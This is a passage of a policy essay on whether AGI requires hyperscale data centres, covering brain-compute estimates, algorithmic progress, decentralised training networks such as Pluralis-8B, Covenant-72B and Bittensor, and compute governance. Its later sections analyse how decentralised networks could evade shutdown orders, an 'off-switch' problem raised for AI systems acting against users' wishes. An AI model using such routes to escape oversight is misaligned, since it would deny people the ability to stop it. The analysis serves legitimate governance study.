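Little of the capability gap between INTELLECT-1 and Claude Fable 5.2 seems to come from training over the internet, since INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which took a similar amount of computation to train. Claude Fable 5.2 came two years later and almost certainly used far more computation, along with better data and much more reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these contributed to the gap.

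Growth in training computation also explains less of AI progress than it used to. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures, and attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One estimate is that reasoning improves models about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training would. However, reasoning models need much more computing power to run, so part of the demand for chips has moved from training to inference.

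Research uses a lot of computing power too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divides its computing roughly equally between research and serving users. Small experiments can also mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a method that works very well in a large model may improve a small one only modestly, or even make it worse. A group with little hardware could therefore test the right idea and reject it.

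This is a strong reason to expect the first AGI to come from a large data centre if developers keep improving current methods. It is weaker evidence that AGI needs one, because the record covers only one family of methods, and the companies with the most chips also have the most money for researchers and data.

### A lifetime of computation

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does. Its main method counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and reproducing the effect of a signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷.

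He compared this range with estimates from other methods, such as scaling up from computer models of the retina and calculating the most computation that the brain's energy supply could support. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He described the figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations, and neuroscientists don't agree on them.

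At the central figure, thirty years of life come to

10¹⁵ × 30 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP

or about twice the computation used to train Covenant-72B. The other rates give very different results:

| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Thirty years (FLOP) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | A third of Pluralis-8B |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | Twice Covenant-72B |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | A fifth of Grok 4 |
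| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | About 1,900 times Grok 4 |

Even at the top of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible for the brain's computing power, a person learns to think with less computation than was used to train Grok 4. If that is right, intelligence does not inherently require a hyperscale data centre, and a better algorithm might learn to think on hardware that a decentralised network could gather.

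Nobody has that algorithm, though. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much computation as the central estimate for a human lifetime and still didn't produce AGI. The estimate also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its chips busy, which are the hardest requirements for scattered machines to meet.

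The brain's rate of computation also matters for running AGI. If the world has 40 million H100-equivalents running at 30% of their peak speed, together they perform about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP per second. That is enough for 24 million human-speed minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, or less than 1% of the world's workers. Under OpenAI's economic definition, AGI might therefore need far more chips than exist today, even if training the first copy took only a few hundred.

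### The case for a single graphics card

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work and how to make it safe, makes the most radical argument against dependence on hyperscale data centres. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one gaming card could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it. He expects this from a new kind of algorithm, and doesn't think language models will ever reach human level.

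Byrnes estimated the hardware needed in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The essay starts from Carlsmith's method and takes the lower figures of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second, at one FLOP each. Byrnes then argues that a computer could do the brain's work without imitating its nerve cells. For comparison, a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same sum. He thinks this might save another factor of 100, though he says he has no detailed justification for the number. He treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very cautious upper limit, and an RTX 4090 gaming card can perform 8.3 × 10¹³. He gives a 75% chance that one such card would be enough, provided researchers had a few years to refine the algorithm.

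The argument is weaker on memory. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which would fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, partly because of a man who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That is too much for the card, but a desktop computer like NVIDIA's DGX Spark could hold it. Byrnes admits that he might be wrong to count stored information instead of synapses, in which case the AI could need 10 to 100 terabytes. Holding 100 terabytes would take more than 4,000 of the gaming cards.

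Byrnes expects training to need less than a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, which puts the upper limit at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. One RTX 4090 would take over seven years to do that much, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that a single card might need "many months". But he thinks researchers would use something like ten H100s, which could finish in about two months at the speed of Meta's chips. Pluralis' network has already done more computation than this. If Byrnes is right, the number of machines has not been an obstacle for some time, and only the algorithm is missing.

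Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he believes they all run roughly the same learning procedure. The instructions for building the brain have to fit in the human genome, which holds only about 750 megabytes. Yet humans invented farming, science and computers with this one design, which has hardly changed since prehistory. Language models, by contrast, get most of their ability from imitating human text, which he thinks limits how capable they can become.

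Byrnes responded in 2025 to the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful algorithm, pointing out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof made with AI settled the problem in November 2026. The example still shows that an important idea can go undiscovered for a very long time, but the proof makes it more likely that AI systems trained in large data centres will help to find the next algorithm. Byrnes had expected language models to be no more than useful tools in that search.

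### Evolution, experience and the cost of finding out

Counting only one lifetime leaves out what the brain inherits. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a reply to Byrnes and others, argues that people learn quickly because they start with good assumptions. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of seeing, moving and dealing with other people. The essay describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues changed the look of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. People finished the original in under two minutes but needed more than twenty for the altered version.

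The essay concludes that most ways of making AI learn from less experience would take more computation than current systems use. For instance, a model could plan by simulating many possible outcomes, which needs less real experience but more computation. Another popular view is that the brain learns quickly because it is so large. If each of its 100 trillion synapses corresponds to one weight, storing the weights as 16-bit numbers would take 200 terabytes, the combined memory of 2,500 H100s. AGI would then need a data centre, though not necessarily a hyperscale one.

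In the comments, Byrnes replies that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain from the senses is visual, yet people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent, so a rich supply of experience can't be the main explanation. He also points out that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years exploring the world in general and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The small genome limits how much built-in knowledge evolution can provide. This is a good reason to think that the algorithm has a short description, but finding a short description can still take an enormous amount of searching.

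Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which might be roughly a human lifetime's worth, costs about $200,000 and could cost $30,000 within five years. (At the rental prices for Covenant-72B's servers, it would cost more like $1.6 million.) A university could afford one experiment of that size, but if the search took 500 of them, it would cost $100 million at $200,000 each. Researchers could avoid much of this expense by working on smaller models, unless the method they are looking for only works at full size.

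The most damaging reply to Byrnes, made in the first comment on his essay, is that an inefficient version of any new algorithm will come before an efficient one. The inefficient version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and someone with a large cluster could run it long before anyone got it to work on a gaming card. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, that is about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what it took to train Grok 4. AGI could then arrive in a hyperscale data centre even if it didn't need one in the long run.

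Byrnes thinks a small group might skip this stage. Far more people experiment on small clusters than on huge ones, and a start-up or university that found the algorithm might improve it on the machines it already had before trying to raise money for a bigger system. That is possible, but new methods usually start out inefficient, and companies with idle capacity would have good reason to try a promising one at scale.

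### How quickly training gets cheaper

AGI could also move out of large data centres gradually, as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though better data accounts for part of it. If developers needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score one year and 10²⁴ the next, progress was tenfold.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied only the initial stage of training in language models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) lists three sources that all give 3-fold or 4-fold.

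The high figure is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on AI development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training such as reinforcement learning. For each of twelve levels of ability, it tracks how quickly the smallest amount of computation needed to reach that level fell. The yearly reductions range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, with a weighted average of about 60-fold and a median of 16-fold. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which took unusually large amounts of computation to train, lowers the average to 44-fold and doesn't change the median. A critic in the comments says developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the tests. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure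 would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Epoch AI reviewed this and other work, and its best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. In most studies, researchers have few models to work with and have to guess how much computation many of them used. They also tend to assume, wrongly, that all developers have equally good methods at any given time.

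The rate greatly affects how soon small developers could match Grok 4. The table shows how long that would take with a fixed amount of computation, counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025. The gaming card is an RTX 4090, which performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at full speed.

| Yearly progress | With a run the size of Covenant-72B | With one gaming card for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6 years | 11 years |
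| 10-fold | 3 years | 5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 3 years |

These times are probably too short for a group that has to work alone, because some of the measured progress depends on larger models. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's ability and took only 3% as much computation to train. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the original. A decentralised network that trains on text from a leading model also relies on someone else's data centre.

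Better data also costs money. Surge AI, a supplier of training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025, and the leading developers spend billions on data. A network of volunteers with enough chips could still fall behind because it couldn't pay for the same data.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Small developers may not get the full benefit of better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without many of the main improvements since 2012 and measured a gain of less than 10-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test brought the total to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had calculated for the same period.

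Most of the difference may come from improvements that help large models more than small ones. The most important was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Epoch AI estimates from the study's curves that the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the typical large run of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they got a total gain of 3,360-fold. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

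They conclude that larger companies have gained more from algorithmic progress than smaller ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* agrees that many past improvements worked better at larger scale, but treats this as only weak evidence against using past trends to predict progress.

The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The study also didn't test better data or reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the progress since 2023.

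Even if the result holds, it harms decentralised training less than it first appears to. The "small" runs in the study used around 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a gaming card can do in a couple of minutes. Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B both used more computation than the study's typical large run of 2023, so decentralised networks of this size are already large enough to get most of the past gains. They would lose out if the next big improvement worked best at an even larger scale. On the trend between Epoch AI's two figures, the Transformer's advantage grows about 18-fold when computation grows 1,000-fold, so a similar breakthrough would help the owner of a Grok 4-sized cluster far more than it would help Covenant AI.

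### Catching up and staying ahead

Better algorithms, like better communication methods, help the companies with the most chips too. Suppose a network can use 5 × 10²³ FLOP for a training run and a company can use 5 × 10²⁶. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, the network can train a model that would previously have taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the company can train one that would have taken 5 × 10²⁷, which is still 1,000 times as much.

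Pilz, Heim and Brown described both results in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They call the first result the access effect, because more people can reach a given level of ability, and the second the performance effect, because everyone can get more from their hardware. They expect the largest developers to discover new abilities first and smaller ones to reach them later.

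The implications for AGI depend on whether a fixed level of ability is enough. A group that only wants a system as capable as a person could wait until training one became cheap, and at tenfold progress a year, a 1,000-fold shortage of computing power would delay it by about three years. Waiting would not help a group that wants to compete with the best systems, because by the time it had trained a human-level system, the large companies might have something much more capable or be running millions of copies.

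### Systems designed to be decentralised

Some researchers want to build general intelligence from parts that can work separately, instead of spreading the training of one big model over many machines. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, leads two of the best-known efforts. SingularityNET, which he co-founded in 2017, is a blockchain-based marketplace where developers offer AI services and customers pay for them in cryptocurrency. Those customers can be other AI programs, so one service could in principle pay several others to finish a job.

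Hyperon is a software framework for building the intelligence itself. It stores facts, goals and programs in the Atomspace, a shared network of linked items that can extend over many machines. Neural networks, logical reasoning and other methods read from this network and write to it, so one method can use what another has found, and the system can modify its own programs.

This might suit slow connections better than training a large neural network does. A machine that holds the relevant facts can reach a conclusion on its own and send it to the others as a short statement, instead of exchanging billions of gradients. But a chain of reasoning that needed 1,000 facts from distant machines, one after another, would spend 40 seconds waiting if each request took 40 milliseconds. Hyperon would therefore work better over the internet the more often it could keep related facts on the same machine.

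These projects aim for general intelligence but have not yet achieved it. Neither seems to have published a test in which its system approaches the general ability of leading language models. Goertzel's approach is evidence that serious researchers see another route to AGI, but no one has yet measured how much computing power that route would need. SingularityNET announced plans in 2024 to build supercomputers for this work, so even a project designed to be decentralised may use a lot of hardware in one place.

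The "patchwork AGI" that Tomašev and colleagues proposed would consist of ordinary AI agents, so it doesn't need a new kind of algorithm. It would suit scattered owners because specialist models can be trained separately. Training a hundred of them, each with as much compute as Pluralis-8B, would take about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That is six times as much as Covenant-72B took, but the training runs would never have to exchange any data.

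A hundred modest specialists might not add up to general intelligence. Some agent has to understand the whole task, divide it sensibly and notice when a part has gone wrong, and those are general skills. Errors also build up. If a project has 20 steps and each agent gets its step right 95% of the time, the project succeeds only 36% of the time unless something catches the mistakes. Stronger models make fewer errors and are better at checking, so a system of many agents may still need capable ones.

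Tomašev and colleagues proposed the patchwork as a possibility that safety researchers should prepare for, but didn't build one. Today's capable agents, including those on home or office computers, run on models trained in large data centres. Connecting such models spreads out their use and perhaps their ownership, but it doesn't replace the training that made them capable. A fairer test would be a network made only of models like Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, which nobody seems to have tried yet.

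## Who controls a decentralised network, and whether it can be stopped

One company can control a network whose machines have hundreds of owners. It may control how the copies of the model synchronise, which Kryś and colleagues call algorithmic centralisation, or who does which work, which they call operational centralisation. The evidence comes from a few networks' design documents and one public dispute, so it shows who controlled those networks but not who would control a future one.

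### Agora's gatekeeper

Every machine that joined the Pluralis-8B run had to go through the Authorizer, a server that Pluralis operated. It checked each machine's hardware, connection and software, limited how many could join at once, and assigned each one to a stage of the model. Pluralis could change the entry requirements during the run.

The Authorizer gave each admitted machine a signed digital credential. Other machines could check the signature themselves, so training traffic didn't have to pass through the Authorizer. But the credentials soon expired, and Pluralis could expel a machine by not renewing its credential. Avraham and colleagues wanted a network with no leader during training, but they couldn't let in every machine that applied. They describe the Authorizer as "a single admission and trust authority", which is clearly operational centralisation.

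Pluralis also controlled synchronisation. Only its own machines calculated the averages that kept the workers in each stage similar. It did this for reliability, because if a machine dropped out while averaging its share of the weights, every worker in the stage would miss that part of the update. Agora doesn't strictly fit the definition of algorithmic centralisation, which refers to a single server, because several machines did this job. But one company owned them all, and that matters more here than the number of servers.

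Pluralis couldn't log in to a contributor's machine, and knew only what the machine reported and what appeared in the network's shared directory. It could shut a machine out of the run but couldn't delete the weights stored on it.

### Four parties to Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B had no central machine for merging contributions, because each peer calculated the average itself. In this respect the run was less centralised than Agora. But the peers' copies of the model would stay identical only if every peer merged the same contributions, so a validator chose which ones to merge, using the Gauntlet scores. A peer that the validator left out could keep training, but its work did not affect the shared model.

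Participants kept their contributions in their own storage accounts at Cloudflare. Lidin and colleagues explain that participants had to let the network read these accounts. Covenant AI directed the run, and Bittensor registered and paid the peers.

Control of the run was split between Covenant AI, the leading validator, Cloudflare and the people who ran Bittensor. None had as much power over it as Pluralis had over Agora, but each could have disrupted it. Covenant AI fell out publicly with Bittensor in April 2026, a month after announcing the finished model.

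### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Bittensor consists of many subnets, each paying people for a particular kind of work. The network regularly issues new TAO, its main cryptocurrency, and shares it among the subnets. These payments, called emissions, are a subnet's main income. Each subnet also has its own token, known as alpha, which investors buy with TAO. Covenant AI ran three subnets: one for training models from scratch, one for supplying computing power, and one for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

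On 9 April Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, announced that the company was leaving. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported his statement, in which he said that Bittensor's promise that no single entity controls it "is a lie". Three people hold the keys needed to upgrade the network, a group known as the Triumvirate. Dare claimed that Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, effectively controlled this group and changed the network whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of four actions against Covenant AI:

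- suspending the emissions to its subnets
- removing its power to moderate its own community channels
- declaring its infrastructure obsolete without consulting anyone
- selling large amounts of tokens, in public view, at moments of conflict to put pressure on the company.

Steeves denied the charges the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend emissions and had no privileges beyond those of any TAO holder. He said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all the emissions meant for contributors. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts in a channel on the chat service Discord, but said that Dare had been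 removing honest criticism and that he later restored Dare's ability to delete posts. He also said that Dare had closed his own channels and that the complaint about infrastructure was unclear to him. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

On emissions, both men could be partly right. According to a Bittensor roadmap (2026), each subnet's share of emissions since December 2025 has depended on how much TAO flows into it, minus how much flows out. Suppose investors put 1,000 TAO into a subnet and one large holder withdraws 600. The net flow drops from 1,000 to 400, and the subnet's share of emissions drops too. Steeves could therefore have reduced Covenant AI's income by selling, with no special access to the network. A sale as small as he describes would probably not have cut off that income altogether.

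Dare's own sales damaged his credibility. Critics said he had sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, as he left. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* reported on 10 April that nobody had independently verified this. TAO Daily, which covers Bittensor and generally favours it, later cited blockchain records of two transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, in *The Bittensor Schism*. The price of TAO fell from about $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, and fell further the next day. If Dare sold first, he avoided losses that his own statement caused. That would be good reason to question his motives, but it wouldn't be evidence about who controls Bittensor.

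People who knew both men mostly took Steeves's side. Siam Kidd, who manages a fund that invests in Bittensor, gave a less ideological account, according to CryptoSlate's *Bittensor sheds $900 million in market value as key AI developer exits*. He said the quarrel began when Dare deleted critical messages on Discord and Steeves stopped him, after which Steeves sold some tokens and Dare walked out. Will Squires, a co-founder of Macrocosmos, said that Steeves had funded Covenant AI's training subnet, designed its first payment scheme and hired its first staff, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. Kidd and Squires both have businesses that depend on Bittensor, and Macrocosmos competes with Covenant AI. Their praise for Steeves's generosity doesn't answer Dare's main charge and, if anything, suggests that the network relied heavily on him.

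### What Bittensor's own documents say

In 2024 Bittensor's Senate could block its Triumvirate, whose members were employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which created the network. According to Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), a member of the Triumvirate could put a proposal into effect only after it won a majority in the Senate, whose seats went to the participants with the most TAO behind them.

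The Senate no longer exists. Bittensor's *Governance*, which describes the system in mid-2026, says that token holders have no on-chain vote and that any two of the foundation's three keys can authorise upgrades and other privileged operations. The roadmap, from two months before the dispute, called this a "centralized model" that had helped Bittensor get started and now had to change. It also shows that the foundation directly controlled the computers that add new blocks to the chain.

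Bittensor had therefore already conceded that a small group was in control. Whether Steeves personally controlled that group is much less certain. The most specific evidence comes from Tao Papers, a website that appeared on the day Dare left. According to the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained, the site claims that 38 of 41 network upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two key holders approved them within minutes. Such quick approval could mean that they signed whatever he sent them, or that the three had agreed on the changes beforehand. The site relies on unnamed whistleblowers, and its timing suggests that somebody coordinated it with Dare's announcement.

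Steeves apologised on 11 April for token holders' losses, according to MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026). He also proposed tying the ownership of a subnet to how many tokens its owner locks up for the long term, so that investors would have warning before an owner sold up. The first of these locks took effect in May, as TAO Daily's *Conviction Finally Started Shipping* reported. The reform was meant to reduce central control, and investors would eventually be able to replace a subnet's owner. But the people who held the keys first had to enable this with a privileged transaction, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*.

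A broader reform, set out in Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026, last updated in August), has not yet gone live. Two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve a proposal, which would then go to a panel of at most 32 people, made up of the largest stakeholders and the owners of the most valuable subnets. The proposal would fail if 51% voted against it. Otherwise it would take effect automatically within about two days. The panel would place no check on the Triumvirate until its seats are filled. It would also represent wealth more than headcount, since half its seats go to the accounts with the largest stakes.

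### Stopping a run in progress

An authority could have halted the Pluralis-8B run through one company, Pluralis. It owned every machine in the model's first and last stages, and training could not continue without them because they took in the text and calculated the loss. Switching off the Authorizer alone would have stopped the run more slowly, because machines already taking part could continue until their credentials expired.

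Covenant-72B offered more places to intervene. If Cloudflare had closed the peers' accounts, they could no longer have exchanged work, and their copies of the model would have diverged. If the leading validator had stopped, nobody would have supplied the list of contributions to merge. The holders of Bittensor's keys could have changed the rules of the blockchain that registered the peers. Authorities could also have targeted payments, for example by ordering exchanges to stop trading the tokens. That would have taken longer to work, but a peer paying about $50 an hour for its server would lose $1,200 a day if its tokens became worthless.

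These methods depend on where people are, because a court can give orders to a company in its own country much more easily than to an anonymous validator abroad. Even so, neither network could have continued for long in the same form without the identifiable companies it depended on.

Stopping a run doesn't erase what it has already produced. Each peer in the Covenant-72B network held the whole model, so a shutdown halfway through would have left different owners holding about twenty copies of a partly trained model. Each contributor to Pluralis-8B held only one stage of the model, and only Pluralis had the rest.

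### After the weights are public

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Covenant AI published Covenant-72B, including intermediate versions, under an Apache licence. The licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the model, and Covenant AI can't revoke it. A website can take down its copy, but people who have already downloaded the model will still have theirs.

How a model was trained does not affect whether it can be recalled once its weights are released. GLM-5.3 was trained in a data centre, and it is as impossible to recall as a model trained on a decentralised network, and far more capable. A decentralised network could, in principle, keep its weights private, and a company with one data centre can release its own.

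Kryś and colleagues argue that authorities keep some control even after a model's weights are published, because running the model for many users takes specialised chips, which mostly sit in large data centres and cost more than most people can afford. In NVIDIA's test of GLM-5.3, eight linked desktop computers produced 67 tokens per second in total. At that rate, running 1,000 AI agents at once, each writing 30 tokens per second, would take about 450 such groups, or 3,600 computers. Renting data-centre chips would be more practical, but the owner of the chips could then cut off access.

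The argument is weaker where a few copies can do serious harm. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost roughly $1,000 each, and an attack like that doesn't require a thousand agents. How well the argument applies to AGI depends on what hardware AGI needs. If a human-level system needs racks of data-centre chips to run, authorities will have someone to approach. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card would be enough, this safeguard disappears, regardless of who trained the system or where.

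### The "no off-switch" problem

Kryś and colleagues are more worried about a network with no central point, whose participants would train or run a model together. Some AI safety proposals rely on being able to stop a system that is acting against its users' wishes or that criminals are misusing, but such a network would have no company or anyone else that a court could order to stop it. Combining small machines would also undermine the argument that large-scale use needs a data centre. Kryś and colleagues think the problem would be worse with AI agents, which act on their own over long periods.

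People who build these networks acknowledge the problem. Kryś and colleagues cite a 2024 discussion of it by Long of Pluralis and report that the field has no clear solution. Pluralis' work on weights that nobody can copy makes the question harder. A model that existed only inside a network would vanish if the network stopped, so in one way it would be easier to get rid of than a model that anyone can download, but only if someone could stop the network.

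Some developers are drawn to decentralised networks partly because they are hard to stop. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* describes Bittensor's goal as a chain that is "harder to shut down" and harder for any central party to control. Supporters want protection from censorship and from companies that might withdraw a service. The same property would protect a dangerous system, because it would make justified orders to stop harder to enforce as well as unjustified ones.

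Bitcoin shows that a decentralised network can survive determined opposition. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, it hosted a large part of the network, but miners elsewhere replaced the lost computing power within months. However, Bitcoin's machines perform simple calculations that need almost no communication. A network running a large AI model has to move far more data between much more expensive machines, and so far every large training run has relied on a company to keep it going. The worry is that developers will succeed in building a training network that can't be stopped, but none exists yet.

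The capability of such a network's models also matters. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other models. As long as the best open-weight models come from data centres and are much stronger than Covenant-72B, that added danger is small. It would grow if companies stopped publishing their weights.

### Who answers for the model

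Covenant-72B was built from about 105,000 separate contributions (16.9 per round over 6,190 rounds) from at least 70 peers. If the model caused harm, tracing the fault to one of them would be very difficult. Legal responsibility usually falls on whoever organised the work instead. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places most duties on a model's "provider", the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Covenant AI and Pluralis both seem to fit this description, since each designed its model, chose the training text and announced the result as its own. Someone who only lent a graphics card seems more like a supplier.

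The harder case is a network that has no such organiser, or whose organiser has left. American courts have dealt with a similar case in finance, that of Ooki DAO, which ran software for trading cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, makes decisions by votes among people who hold its tokens, usually without registering as a company. The founders first ran the software through an ordinary company. When they handed it over to the token holders, they suggested that regulators would then be unable to reach it.

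The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, fined the founders and sued the DAO in September 2022. The DAO had no office, so the CFTC delivered the legal papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this method in December, ruling that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a category that also covers clubs and other informal groups. In June 2023 he ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and take down its website.

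The case shows that calling an organisation decentralised doesn't put it outside the law. Its value as a precedent is limited because the DAO never appeared in court and lost by default. The case also left open how much individual members might owe. The CFTC argued that anyone who had voted with their tokens was a member, but one of its own commissioners dissented. In a separate lawsuit in 2023, over money users had lost in a theft, another federal judge in California let a claim proceed on the theory that token holders in the DAO's predecessor were business partners. Each partner can be liable for all of a partnership's debts.

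Under this reasoning, legal liability for an AI network would tend to fall on the people who control it. Bittensor's three key holders resemble Ooki DAO's voters more than its ordinary token holders do, because ordinary holders have no vote. A validator who decides which contributions enter a model has more influence over it than the peers who submit them. If a network gave every contributor a vote on how to train its model, those contributors might take on a legal risk that few of them expect. No court appears to have decided such a case about an AI model.

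Judgments are also easier to win than to enforce. Closing a website stops most people from using a service, but it doesn't stop software that runs on other people's machines. An order to pay damages recovers little if the members are anonymous or have no money. Enforcement against Agora would be comparatively easy, because Pluralis kept a permanent record of contributors' accounts and machines.

### The case for spreading AI out

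The main argument for decentralisation is political. If AI systems come to do much of an economy's work, whoever controls them could gain great power over everyone else, and people who depend on a few companies would have little to bargain with. Kryś and colleagues see cheap, collectively owned models as one possible protection for both countries and individuals. They take no position on whether decentralised AI would be good overall.

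Spreading out the machines is not enough to achieve this. One company was in charge of Pluralis-8B even though it had 176 operators, and three keys were enough to control Bittensor and its many subnets. A share in the decisions would protect people, as would the ability to leave and take the model with them. Covenant AI's departure is a fairly encouraging example of the second. The company lost its place in the payment system but kept its methods, and everyone else kept the model. MEXC reported that participants were already reviving the three subnets from published code. This is better evidence for the value of open code and weights than for what other subnet owners took it to prove, that the network didn't depend on any one person. Open code and weights would have had the same effect if Covenant AI had trained the model in a single data centre.

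Private data may be a stronger reason to train in many places. Kryś and colleagues point out that language models learn mainly from public text, while far more data sits in private conversations, car sensors and security cameras. Its owners often don't want to give it to an AI company. With federated learning, each of ten hospitals could train a copy of a model on its own patients' records and send out only the changes to the weights. The records would stay in the hospital. Keeping data inside the country in this way could also help governments that want to cooperate on AI without giving up control of their citizens' data.

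This benefit isn't automatic either. Changes to the weights can reveal some of the data behind them, so the hospitals would need further protections. Strangers' work also becomes harder to check. A Gauntlet validator, for instance, can't test a contribution on the peer's own text if that text is secret. Private data therefore suits a group of known institutions better than a network anyone can join, and such a group can use a central coordinator without losing the benefit. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were both trained on public web text, so neither tested training on private data.

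Decentralisation could also make AI developers less dependent on a few suppliers. A university that can't get time on a large cluster might pool its machines with other universities, and a company that loses its contract with one cloud provider could keep using its other providers. Existing networks have only partly achieved this. Covenant AI needed no hyperscale data centre of its own, but it still depended on Cloudflare, Bittensor and NVIDIA's chips.

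## Whether oversight based on computing power still works

Many proposals for overseeing AI start with chips, because a court can give orders only to people it can identify and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. This approach, which policy researchers call compute governance, involves tracking or limiting the computing power that AI developers need. It mostly assumes that the most dangerous models will come from a few enormous data centres, so decentralised training worries its supporters. The evidence on whether they are right to worry consists of laws and policy analysis, mostly about cases that haven't happened yet.

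### Why chips are easier to regulate than software

Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, give four reasons for focusing on computing power:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which nobody can buy or run inconspicuously.
- It is excludable. A government can keep physical chips from particular buyers, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.
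- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform.
- Its supply is concentrated. Very few companies can design advanced chips or build the machines that make them.

OpenAI employed some of the researchers behind this work, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that readers may suspect a bias towards AI developers.

Training across multiple sites changes little for oversight based on computing power. Epoch AI's 23-site design still needs hundreds of megawatts at each site and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre, which no company could build unnoticed. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that only around a dozen companies own data centres able to supply a frontier training run, even one spread across several locations, and that governments could easily track those companies' chip purchases. A single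 operator also has complete records of its run, however many sites it uses.

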